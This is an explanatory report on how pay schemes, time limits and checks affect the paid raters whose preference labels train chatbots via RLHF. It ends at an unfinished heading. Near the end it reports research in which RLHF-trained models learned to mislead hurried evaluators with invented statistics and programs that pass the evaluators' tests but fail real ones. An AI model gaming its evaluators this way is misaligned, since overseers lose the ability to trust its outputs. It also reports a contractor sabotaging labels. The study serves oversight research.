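# How pay, time pressure and language model use by paid raters affect the human judgments used to train AI

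## How does a paid rater's choice end up shaping an AI model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. A person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. The developer collects many of these labels and uses them to train the chatbot to give the kind of response that people pick. For the best-known chatbots, most of these people are paid raters, who work as contractors or through an online platform.

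Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because nobody has written a formula for a helpful, well-pitched answer. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. Developers first train a model to answer questions, and they also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly affects a model's style and how well it meets preferences that are hard to quantify. Raters therefore influence how a chatbot talks to someone who is upset more than whether it can do algebra.

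Lambert puts the price of a human label at $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a language model can supply a judgment for less than a cent. Developers use many model judgments, but the leading labs still treat human preference data as an advantage over their competitors. Whether they get the human judgment they pay for depends on the rater's pay, the time pressure, how the work is checked, and how tempted the rater is to let a chatbot do it.

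### One comparison

In an example from Lambert's book, a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation the next day. One response says they will be fine and should practise the slides and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick run-through and a couple of points to get across, and then recommends rest. Neither response is wrong, so a rater who prefers the second is making a judgment about manner, with no correct answer to check it against.

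At OpenAI, a message like that could go to a contractor on Project Lily, where hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described the project in September, based on leaked internal documents. The contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. They don't see the username, but they may see a summary of what that user has asked about before. They then summarise what they believe the user wants, and rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's responses.

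According to one instruction guide, an excellent response should be accurate and helpful in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Patel (2026) reports in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under ‘Project Lily’* that reviewers also look for condescension, emojis, flattery and "AI-speak", and that the rules forbid the chatbot to claim human experience. A reply to the panicking presenter that opened with "I know what that's like" would break that last rule, even if it sounded kind. Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules keep changing and often clash. The pay was more than $50 an hour.

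Other AI companies besides OpenAI also have people review chats. Anthropic has confirmed that it uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

A simple way to turn a set of ratings into a preference label is to pair the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. More commonly, raters compare responses directly, on a scale of perhaps five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Even then, Lambert notes, developers have often trained only on the direction of the preference, not its strength. The resulting record contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. A careless label, given without weighing the responses, has the same form as a considered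 one, and the record doesn't show whether the rater spent twelve minutes or twelve seconds on it.

### From labels to scores

The developer next trains a second model, the reward model, on the labels. This is usually a copy of the language model behind the chatbot, with a small layer added so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Since a comparison contains no such number, the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response A has the score *r*<sub>A</sub> and response B the score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a rater prefers A is

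$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Solving the formula for the gap gives the natural logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*). If 60% of raters prefer the warm reply to the blunt one, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A 90% preference would need a gap of about 2.2.

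Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each label carries a penalty of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice. Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies and 60 choose the warm one. If the scores are equal, the penalty is 0.69 for every label. If the warm reply scores 0.41 higher, the penalty is 0.51 for each of the 60 labels that favor it and 0.92 for each of the other 40. The average is then 0.67, the lowest possible. A gap of 2.2 raises the average to 0.98 because the penalties for the 40 dissenting labels become much larger.

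In the standard setup, each pair of responses gets one label from one rater, as in the model in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The reward model has to learn whatever the preferred responses have in common across many different prompts, so a rater's choice between two responses about a presentation can affect the reply to someone worried about an exam.

The chatbot then generates responses to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make the wording of high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats many times, and no person needs to read the responses because the reward model stands in for the rater. Any pattern in the raters' labels can become a target of training, including one that nobody intended. Lambert calls the score a proxy at best. Too much optimization keeps raising the score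 after the responses stop improving, so developers limit how far the chatbot can drift from its starting point. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but they still depend on the same labels.

Labels are also most useful when the rated responses come from the current version of the chatbot or a closely related one, so a developer who relies on human labels has to keep buying new ones as the chatbot changes.

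### Developer, vendor, rater

Developers buy much of this work through vendors, companies that recruit, pay and check raters. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as vendors, with OpenAI and Meta among the customers. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it works with contractors to help improve the quality of its training data. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) refers to agencies that manage upwards of 10,000 contractors for OpenAI. Some of these contractors lost the work for using AI to do it, as Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, though vendors' contractors do other work besides comparing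 responses.

The chain of companies between a rater and an AI developer can be long, as it is at Google. Thousands of people rate the output of its Gemini chatbot and its AI search summaries under contract to GlobalLogic, which is owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which one of these raters described having to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes. Google has also bought rating work from Accenture and, earlier, from Appen.

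Lambert describes, from the buyer's side, how a developer purchases labels from a vendor. The two settle a contract and then agree on instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases. The labels arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the developer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. A small contract costs about $500,000, which buys at most 500,000 labels at a dollar or more each.

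If the chatbot then performs poorly, the developer can hardly trace the problem to the rater responsible. Liu and colleagues point out that a model's performance is a late and noisy measure that mixes the work of many raters. The vendor therefore has to manage raters by what it can observe while they work, using pay and checks.

### Pay and checks

Raters' pay takes three main forms. A piece rate is a fixed payment per finished task, however long it takes. Hourly pay covers all the time worked. Hourly pay with a time allowance covers the time worked only up to a limit for each task. The table compares what a rater earns per hour under each form, using made-up rates that all come to $30 an hour when a task takes 10 minutes.

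| Time spent on each task | Piece rate of $5 | $30 an hour | $30 an hour, 10-minute allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $50 | $30 | $30 |
| 10 minutes | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| 15 minutes | $20 | $30 | $20 |

An advertised hourly rate does not show whether each task has a time allowance. Mercor's job postings in January 2026 ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, according to Fortune (2026). In the Glassdoor review *Dishonest, disorganized, and exploitive organization*, an Outlier contributor complains of often having to pause the task timer to do the research that a good quality rating required, which cut the real rate of pay. One anonymous review is weak evidence about Outlier, but it illustrates how the effective rate can fall below the posted one.

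The common checks on raters' work are these:

- An eligibility filter admits only people with a certain background or record. The AI company Imbue, for a job that involved rating 929 submissions, required at least 500 earlier studies with a 100% approval rating.
- An instruction quiz tests whether the rater has understood the task.
- A gold question is a task with an answer fixed in advance, which the vendor mixes in with real tasks to test the rater.
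- An agreement check scores a rater by how often their labels match those of other raters or a reviewer.
- In expert review, a specialist inspects a sample of the labels. An AI system sometimes does this instead.
- Peer prediction, a family of methods from economics, scores raters by statistical patterns in their answers when no correct answer is known.

All of them get harder to apply when two honest, attentive raters can disagree, as they well might about the panicking presenter.

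### Why some people call it collective input

Preference labels come from a large number of people and influence how a chatbot behaves toward everyone. The standard model treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. If 60% of people would prefer the warm reply, a rater picked at random prefers it with probability 0.6, so fitting a reward model resembles counting votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) disputes that such a count is neutral, since the pooled score depends on whose comparisons went in and how the training combined them, and can act as a hidden rule for weighing some people's preferences against others'. Treating the labels as collective input on how AI should behave also assumes that each one is somebody's considered judgment, which depends on working conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts time pressure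 and ambiguity among the circumstances in which raters judge, and Lambert leaves open whether professional raters, given a set of preferences to follow, report those or their own. Liu and colleagues model the simplest failure: a careful rater chooses as a random member of the population would, while a careless rater picks either reply with equal probability. The careless rater's choices add to the number of labels without adding anyone's opinion. When a rater copies a language model's answer and submits it as their own, the model's output is recorded as a person's judgment.

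## Does paying by the task make raters less careful?

A vendor can count a rater's finished comparisons automatically, but it cannot see how much thought went into them. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a general analysis of such jobs, known as the multitask model. In their model, a worker divides limited attention between several parts of a job, and the employer can measure some parts much better than others. If pay depends only on the measurable part, the worker has a reason to neglect the rest. A flat wage can then serve the employer better than a strong incentive, as long as the worker would take some care without a reward for it.

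The number of comparisons a rater completes is easier to measure than the care they take, and the two compete for the same time. The model therefore predicts that raters paid by the task will produce more labels, with less thought per label, than raters paid by the hour. How much less depends on how careful raters are when nobody rewards them for it. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues expect unmonitored raters to drift into answering at random to save effort. They do not suspect raters of bad intentions, and they also mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as causes of poor labels.

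### What skimming pays

Suppose a vendor pays $1 per comparison. A rater who spends six careful minutes on each one earns $10 an hour, and a rater who skims each one in two minutes earns $30.

Now suppose the vendor audits 5% of the labels by asking a second person to judge the same pair, and a skimmed label is 25 percentage points likelier to fail. There would be a gap of that size if careful raters agreed with the auditor on three pairs out of four and skimmers chose at random. Skimming one comparison then adds 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25 percentage points, to the chance of a failed audit. It also saves four minutes, worth about 67 cents to someone who values their time at $10 an hour. Care pays only if the cost of a failed audit to the rater, in dollars, is more than

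$$\frac{\text{value of the time saved}}{\text{share audited} \times \text{extra chance of failing}} = \frac{0.667}{0.05 \times 0.25} \approx 53$$

The $1 withheld for a failed label is far less than $53. If the rater spends the four saved minutes skimming more comparisons, earning $30 an hour, that time is worth $2 and the $53 rises to $160.

A vendor could threaten to dismiss the rater instead, but someone who earns $10 an hour by careful work and could earn the same elsewhere would lose nothing by being dismissed. Careful raters would also be dismissed, because in this example they fail a quarter of their audits by honestly disagreeing with the auditor. If one failure meant dismissal, a careful rater would last 80 comparisons on average, or eight hours of work, and a skimmer would last 40, or 80 minutes.

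The incentive to be careful is weakest for close calls. If 60% of people prefer the warm reply for the panicking presenter, two careful people chosen at random agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A rater who flips a coin agrees with the auditor 50% of the time, so is only two percentage points more likely to fail the audit than a careful rater. The penalty would have to be about $667 to deter guessing.

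This reasoning assumes that raters think only about money and time, so it shows only what they have a reason to do. Experiments are needed to find out what they actually do, and most have used tasks other than comparing chatbot responses.

### Paying per task or per minute

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) is the most direct test of the two forms of pay, and it used a task from astronomy. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to look at graphs of a star's brightness and draw a box around any dip that a passing planet might have caused. The graphs had simulated dips added, so the researchers knew the right answers. As with a difficult comparison, workers could not be sure they were right, and looking longer generally helped.

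The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid per graph, per box drawn, or per minute. Pay didn't depend on accuracy, and workers could stop whenever they liked. The researchers aimed for about $4.80 an hour under all three schemes. In a pilot, they had based the piece rates on the pace of unpaid volunteers, but the paid workers went so much faster that some earned over $30 an hour. The researchers therefore cut those rates for the main experiment. The cost per graph in the last column follows from the pay rates and the workers' average speed or number of boxes.

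| Pay | Seconds per graph | Boxes that marked a real dip | Dips found | Hourly earnings | Cost per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 cents per graph | 21 | 66% | 45% | $5.58 | 3.3 cents |
| 2.0 cents per box | 28 | 64% | 49% | $4.80 | 3.7 cents |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 71% | 50% | $4.80 | 4.6 cents |

Workers paid per graph hurried, as the multitask model predicts. Those paid by the minute spent over 60% longer on each graph and were more accurate. Hurrying reduced accuracy most on the hardest graphs, where workers paid per graph missed more dips than any other group. Workers paid per box drew about 1.9 boxes per graph, compared with about 1.4 in the other two groups, and more of their boxes were wrong. Mao and colleagues suspected that workers paid per box might think they saw more planets, without being dishonest.

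Workers on the piece rate were only around five percentage points less accurate, and they were much faster. A buyer could have had seven graphs at the piece rate for the price of five at the per-minute rate. Workers also made an effort without being paid for accuracy. The software forced them to spend at least five seconds on a graph, and those on the piece rate spent four times that. Many said they stopped because they were unsure of the quality of their work. Some of them feared a rejection, which would lower the approval rate that other employers use to filter workers, and some didn't want to hand in bad data. Workers paid by the minute were inactive for 15% of the time, compared with 10% for those paid per graph.

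Another alternative to the piece rate is a quota, where workers get paid only after finishing a bundle of tasks. According to Mao and colleagues, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in an experiment published in 2009 that a quota drew more effort than a piece rate and produced better work for less money. It's unclear whether this would carry over to preference labels, since a rater can click through a bundle of twenty comparisons as carelessly as through one.

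The best-known case for piece rates comes from outside online work. When the Safelite Glass Corporation switched its windshield installers from hourly wages to piece rates, it became 44% more productive and the workers earned more. But the company also had a policy that discouraged shoddy work, and careless labels are harder to detect than badly fitted windshields, which customers are likely to notice.

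### Would a higher rate help?

Raters still have a reason to hurry when the piece rate rises. At $2 a comparison, careful work earns $20 an hour and skimming earns $60, so the gap between them grows from $20 an hour to $40. But a rater who could make only $10 an hour elsewhere now earns $10 an hour more by working carefully on the project. If that rater expects more than about five further hours of work, being dismissed would mean losing over $53. Economists call pay above the going rate an efficiency wage when it makes people work harder to keep the job. Hassairi (2016), in *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*, tested the idea in a field experiment on a US online freelance market and reported that higher wages increased effort.

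Mason and Watts, however, found that higher pay didn't improve the work. In one of their tasks, according to The Penn Gazette, workers at three pay levels put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. Better-paid workers did more of the task but no better. Mason and Watts suggested that being paid more also made workers think they deserved more, so they were no more motivated.

Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found something similar for bonuses that depended on quality. The size of the bonus did not affect effort or quality, but when the bonus changed between two tasks of the same type, both rose after an increase and fell after a cut. If raters respond the same way, a vendor that lowers its rates during a project may get worse labels than one that paid the lower rate all along.

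The clearest evidence that more money can improve work comes from Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They asked 1,000 MTurk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 spelling mistakes they had inserted. Everyone earned base pay of 50 cents. Some workers were offered no bonus, some were guaranteed an extra dollar, and some received the dollar only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Workers in either bonus group found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those without a bonus. Those with the conditional bonus earned an average of 97 cents in total, compared with $1.50 for those guaranteed the dollar.

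Why would a dollar that people get anyway make them more careful? Ho and colleagues think MTurk workers rarely believe that their pay is certain, because the person who posted the task can reject the work. To test this, they told half the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee payment. Among workers without a bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes. The researchers put the idea into a formula for how a worker chooses the quality *q* of the work:

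$$U(q) = p \cdot \Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b \cdot \Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus, and *c*(*q*) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about getting paid for work of quality *q*. The worker picks the *q* that makes *U* largest. A higher base payment encourages better work only if the worker believes that better work is more likely to be paid for. A rater who thinks the vendor pays for every label expects to receive *p* at any level of care, so *p* doesn't affect the choice of *q*.

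Fear of rejection doesn't entirely explain the proofreading results. Among workers who received the unconditional dollar, those with the guarantee found 1.3 fewer mistakes than those without it. Putting the averages together, they still found about 1.5 more than workers who had the guarantee and no bonus, so higher pay seems to have helped even when workers had little reason to fear a rejection. They may not have trusted the guarantee, or they may have felt that a generous fee deserved decent work. In a second experiment, workers looked for differences between pairs of images. They did no better with an unexpected dollar than with the same total announced in advance, which ruled out pleasant surprise as the explanation. Both groups did better than workers paid 50 cents, and those who had to earn the dollar by labelling 80% of the pairs correctly did best.

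Workers are also more likely to say that bonuses increase their effort than that higher pay does. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), 73% of the MTurk workers surveyed said this of bonuses and 49% said it of higher pay. Some added that a bonus works only if they trust the employer to pay it, and that very high pay attracts spammers, which forces attentive workers to rush before the tasks run out. People may not describe their own effort accurately, but the survey also provides some evidence of how they behave. The researchers based the fee on a wage of $15 an hour but still had to discard 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete, though they had deliberately admitted workers with a lower approval rate than usual.

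### When bonuses work

A bonus has to be large enough for workers to notice. In the proofreading task, an extra five cents on top of the 50 cents made little difference, but across all the bonus sizes, each additional dollar went with 1.4 more mistakes found. The target for earning the bonus mattered less. Workers did about equally well whether they had to find 25% or 75% as many mistakes as others had found, but a target of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

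Ho and colleagues use this to explain the weak results in an earlier paper, *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011). That experiment compared fourteen financial and social incentive schemes on a content analysis task, which is closer to rating than proofreading is. Few of the schemes made much difference, but the financial bonuses were only three cents on a base of 30. The two schemes that improved the work tied a worker's pay to other workers' answers, and one of them penalised disagreement. On a question of taste, such a penalty could also teach people to guess the popular answer instead of giving their own.

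Paying more also did not improve work on tasks where extra effort did not help. In proofreading, workers who took longer found more mistakes, 0.42 for each extra minute. But when Ho and colleagues asked people to transcribe handwriting or heavily accented speech, those who took longer were no more accurate, and a $1 bonus made no clear difference. The handwriting was mostly easy, and workers without a bonus already got 95% of the words right. They got only 75% right for the audio clips, which left room to improve, but presumably they could not make out the remaining words however hard they listened.

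The researchers suggest paying a few people a fixed fee before offering bonuses, to see whether those who take longer do better. A developer could run this trial on comparisons where one response contains a factual error, since a rater who checks is more likely to find it. A developer can't run it on the two replies to the panicking presenter, because there is no agreed measure of which rater did better.

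### Has anyone tested this on preference labels?

The experiments on piece rates and higher pay date from 2016 or earlier and used short, low-paid tasks. The tasks of Ho and colleagues, for example, paid about $6 an hour without the bonus. Nobody appears to have published a modern version, in which a developer hires people to compare chatbot responses and randomly assigns them a piece rate or an hourly wage, or a high rate or a low one.

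The closest recent experiment is by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and asked each to choose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like all the others. In that group, people who passed chose the expected response on 92% of the remaining pairs, compared with 81% for people who failed.

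The gold questions therefore helped to identify the better raters. Every participant was offered the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that it made anyone more careful. Even the raters who failed did far better than 50%, which suggests that the coin-flip model exaggerates ordinary carelessness, although the researchers had picked pairs with fairly clear answers. Whether vendors can build good contracts on such tests depends on what the tests measure.

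### What raters earn now

Today's advertised rates are mostly well above what MTurk workers earned in those experiments, but they vary widely between platforms. The AITraining.jobs job board, on which *The AI Training Rate Card* is based, listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The gap was widest in law, medicine and finance, where the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. For English-language roles, hiring in any country, the medians ranged from $12 at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr.

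These categories are broad, so part of the spread must come from differences in the qualifications the platforms ask for. They also include work other than comparing responses. Advertised rates don't show what a person earns, because they leave out how many hours of work the person gets and whether every hour is paid.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet workers' branch and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting would cut $15 an hour to less than $12. The report also lists unpaid training and sudden loss of access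 to work among the reasons data workers struggle financially. The survey is better evidence of take-home pay than a job advertisement, but it is small, comes from organizations that campaign for these workers, and includes people in other kinds of data work, so it can't show the average pay of preference raters.

Unpaid waiting and insecure projects can undermine the benefits of higher pay. If tasks are scarce and pay depends on finishing them, raters have a reason to grab as many as they can before others do. If a project may end next week whatever they do, they also have less to lose from being caught. A rater who earns $10 an hour more than they could elsewhere, and expects only three more hours of work, has $30 at stake, well short of the $53 in the example. Higher pay also would not help raters understand instructions for tasks they have not been trained to do, and 87% of respondents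 to the union's survey said they were regularly given tasks for which they did not have adequate training.

It also might not work on someone who does the job badly on purpose. A contractor who has worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst response to sabotage the training. At other times they "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly". The contractor had felt guilty about doing this kind of work and doubted that the sabotage made much difference among hundreds of other raters. This is one anonymous account, and the contractor described acting out of opposition to the work, not because of low pay. A higher rate might even give such a person a reason to stay. Random choices pull the recorded preference toward 50%, while choosing the worst response pushes it in the wrong direction.

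## What do time limits do to a rater's judgment?

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but a vendor can still pressure raters to rush by limiting the time for each task. Much of the public evidence about these limits comes from people who rate Google's AI and have been describing their work to journalists since 2023.

### Google's raters

Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported the complaints of six contractors who worked on Google's products through companies such as Appen and Accenture. Google later renamed Bard to Gemini. Contractors could earn as little as $14 an hour, and the six said that their tasks had grown in number and complexity as Google raced against OpenAI. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Raters assessed answers about medication doses and state laws without particular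 expertise in either.

Google had partly designed the work to be quick. Its guidelines let raters check for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and did not require "a rigorous fact check" when they judged helpfulness. In one worked example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines classed as a minor error. That seems reasonable for a film, but another example concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, where a wrong number could hurt someone.

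Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the speed of the reviews could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that "a type of AI" flagged raters for taking their time. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. In June, Appen dismissed six workers, citing business conditions. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Appen had dismissed them because of their organizing and Stackhouse's letter. They got their jobs back before the end of the month.

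In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had also made it harder for raters to turn down tasks. Raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the example of a doctor who gets a question about law. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reports that the new rule required raters to take such prompts, rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge. This makes any time limit tighter, because a layperson needs longer than a specialist to check a technical answer.

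In September 2025, one rater told the Guardian of a 10-minute limit per task, and a woman in the same report felt pressured to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone sitting in their car just after the diagnosis, looking up what she was editing, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. The vendor, GlobalLogic, paid its US raters $16 to $21 an hour and its "super raters" $28 to $32, so hourly pay had not removed the time pressure. Allwork.Space, a trade news site, also reported complaints from GlobalLogic workers that strict time limits sacrificed quality for speed.

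Google has responded similarly each time. In 2023, it said that some of the workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, and that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". In 2024, a spokesperson described ratings in aggregate as a way to measure how well Google's systems work, and in 2025 the company again said that they do not directly affect its models. If so, many of these ratings are not strictly preference labels. But Google also said in 2023 that its sliding rating scale gave more precise feedback "to improve these models". Even ratings used only for measurement can matter, because a company that uses them to choose between two versions of a chatbot will carry over the raters' mistakes even if it never trains on the ratings.

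These reports and leaked instructions are good evidence that some projects had tight deadlines, but they can't show how much better the same raters would have done with more time.

### What 15 minutes leaves for checking

A rater comparing two 500-word responses needs a little over four minutes to read them at 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading. Reading the prompt, choosing a response and explaining the choice might take another three minutes. If each response contains ten claims worth checking, the rater has to divide the rest of the time limit among twenty claims.

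| Time limit | Time left for checking | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22 min 50 s | 69 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 7 min 50 s | 24 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 2 min 50 s | 9 seconds |
| 3 minutes | None | None |

Halving the limit from 30 minutes to 15 cuts checking time by about two-thirds, because reading takes as long as before. Twenty-four seconds may be enough to look up when a film came out, but not to find out whether a drug is safe for a patient with kidney disease. With a three-minute limit, the rater can't finish reading.

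Reading speeds vary a lot, so the same limit is much harsher for some raters than for others. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers timed seven people as they each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, but individual medians ranged from under two minutes to about seven. These were stories, so the raters had no facts to look up. If they had needed to check facts under a 10-minute limit, the slowest reader would have had about three minutes left to do so on a typical pair.

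Annotators who worked quickly did not necessarily give worse ratings. One of them was an English major and professional reader, and leaving out that person's ratings changed the overall result about as much as leaving out those of much slower annotators.

### What a rater can judge in a hurry

A rater can see a response's length, headings and bullet points before reading it, and can tell after one reading whether the writing is fluent and sounds confident. A rater can read both short replies to the panicking presenter in under a minute and know which they would rather receive. With more time the rater might reconsider, but they already have all the relevant information.

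Factual accuracy takes longer to check because the evidence is usually outside the response. The rater has to find a source, read it and compare it with the response. To find a flaw in a chain of reasoning, they have to follow each step and perhaps work through the problem themselves. An expert may spot either kind of mistake at once, which is one reason the rule against skipping unfamiliar prompts matters.

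A rater without enough time to check a response has to guess at its quality from features that are easy to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or long. Hurried labels may therefore do more harm than random ones, because if hurried raters keep choosing the more confident answer, the reward model can learn to score confidence highly.

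Time pressure can also change the standard people apply. In an experiment published by Flanagan and colleagues in 2023, people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Some had to answer within four seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) explains that those who waited relied more on the rule's wording, while those who hurried relied more on its purpose. For example, an ambulance that enters a park with a "no vehicles" sign violates the rule's wording but probably not its purpose. A hurried rater might likewise follow the gist of the instructions and forget the details. The experiment is only weak evidence about raters, though, because it involved seconds rather than minutes and didn't use chatbot responses.

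### When a time limit helps

Time limits can improve a rater's judgments. Search engine developers have long hired people to judge whether a document is relevant to a query. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) compared judgments made under various time limits with judgments made without one, using editorial judgments as reference answers. Limiting the time improved the judgments, and 25 to 30 seconds per document gave the best results.

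Maddalena and colleagues ran the experiments on CrowdFlower, a platform for small paid tasks, and concluded that buyers could spend less on relevance judgments without losing quality. A time limit may keep workers from turning to something else halfway through a document or from second-guessing a sound first impression, though both explanations are guesses. Half a minute could plausibly be enough, since a title and a few paragraphs often show what a document is about.

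Wen and colleagues set much harder work. In one task, 35 evaluators recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to read a long passage and a language model's argument for one of two possible answers to a question, then decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words. At 240 words a minute, reading one in full would take about 16 minutes, so the evaluators had time for about a fifth of it. They had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument.

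In the other task, ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. In the reading task, a correct judgment paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50.

The evaluators judged outputs from each model before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on the judgments of people who assessed answers and arguments without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, because the evaluators in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple tests.

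| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgments, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judges | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models were barely more accurate than before, but people believed them more often. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They were making an effort, but even with a bonus they could only be as careful as the time limit allowed. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, 558 seconds compared with 540.

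The models had become better at passing the checks that people had time for. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, while the original model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on writing tests, and some of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluators' tests.

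Relevance judgments differ from this in two ways. First, a quick look at a document usually reveals its topic, while the evidence against a wrong answer may be on a page the evaluator never reaches. Second, nobody had optimized the documents to look relevant to someone with only 30 seconds to read them, whereas a chatbot is trained over many rounds to produce whatever raters approve. A shortcut that raters use to judge its answers may therefore work well at the start and stop working later.

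The experiment by Wen and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the time limit, since all the evaluators had one. People with 30 minutes might have caught most of the errors. The answer key suggests this, because groups of three to five people produced it by reading the passages without a limit.

Giving raters more time might not solve the problem. The reward model that learned from untimed judges increased approved wrong answers by about 24 percentage points, as did the one that learned from Chatbot Arena. The two sources of labels differ in much more than time, so this isn't a fair test of untimed labelling, but it suggests that unhurried labels can still contain mistakes that training will exploit. When the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors fooled people far less often.

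### How quick checks rewarded copying

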